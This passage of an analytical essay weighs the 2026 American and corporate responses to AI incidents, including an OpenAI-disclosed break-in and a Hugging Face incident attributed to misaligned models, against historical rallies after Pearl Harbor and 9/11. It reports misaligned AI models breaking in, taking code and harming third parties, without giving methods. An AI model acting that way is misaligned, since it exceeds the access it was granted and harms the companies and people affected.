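Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after 9/11. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, and it is not binding. Americans did not rally behind the president either, and fewer than a third approved of his handling of AI.

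That comparison is unfair to the response in 2026, because the break-in killed nobody. It also failed Mueller's conditions for a rally, since it was an accident between two technology companies and did not directly involve the president. The German submarine attacks on American destroyers in the autumn of 1941 are a closer match, and they produced no great rally either. By that standard, a summit agreement with China, two inquiries and several interrupted training programmes are a substantial response to the theft of some code.

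### Building up, or getting used to it

People who think small shocks are building a response can point to OpenAI's behaviour. After the first signs in late May, it took more than seven weeks to begin stopping the tests. In September it took about five days to stop the affected training run and announce a much wider pause. The companies now have rules for the next incident, the United States and China each have a contact to call, and AI has become a political issue for a fifth of Americans. If something worse happens, officials will have plans ready, as Nitze's group had in 1950.

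People may instead be coming to accept these events as normal. In late July, a Platformer columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to face what the break-in meant. By October the AI Incident Database had counted more than 260 harmful or nearly harmful events in 2026, most of which caused no national debate. OpenAI released a more dangerous model eight days after its "warning shot" statement. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now lists the company's incidents by month, which is good practice but also makes them look routine.

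Both readings are partly true, but of different groups. The companies learned the most, because they could see exactly what had gone wrong and had the most to lose from a repeat. The government's response depended mainly on Trump, who wanted AI development to continue at full speed. The public was already uneasy in March and is only slightly more uneasy now. It is paying more attention, which could help anyone trying to pass a law, but attention fades. The rally behind Bush after 9/11 faded even though it had far more to sustain it. In the United States, the incidents led almost entirely to company decisions and voluntary promises, which the same companies and president can reverse.
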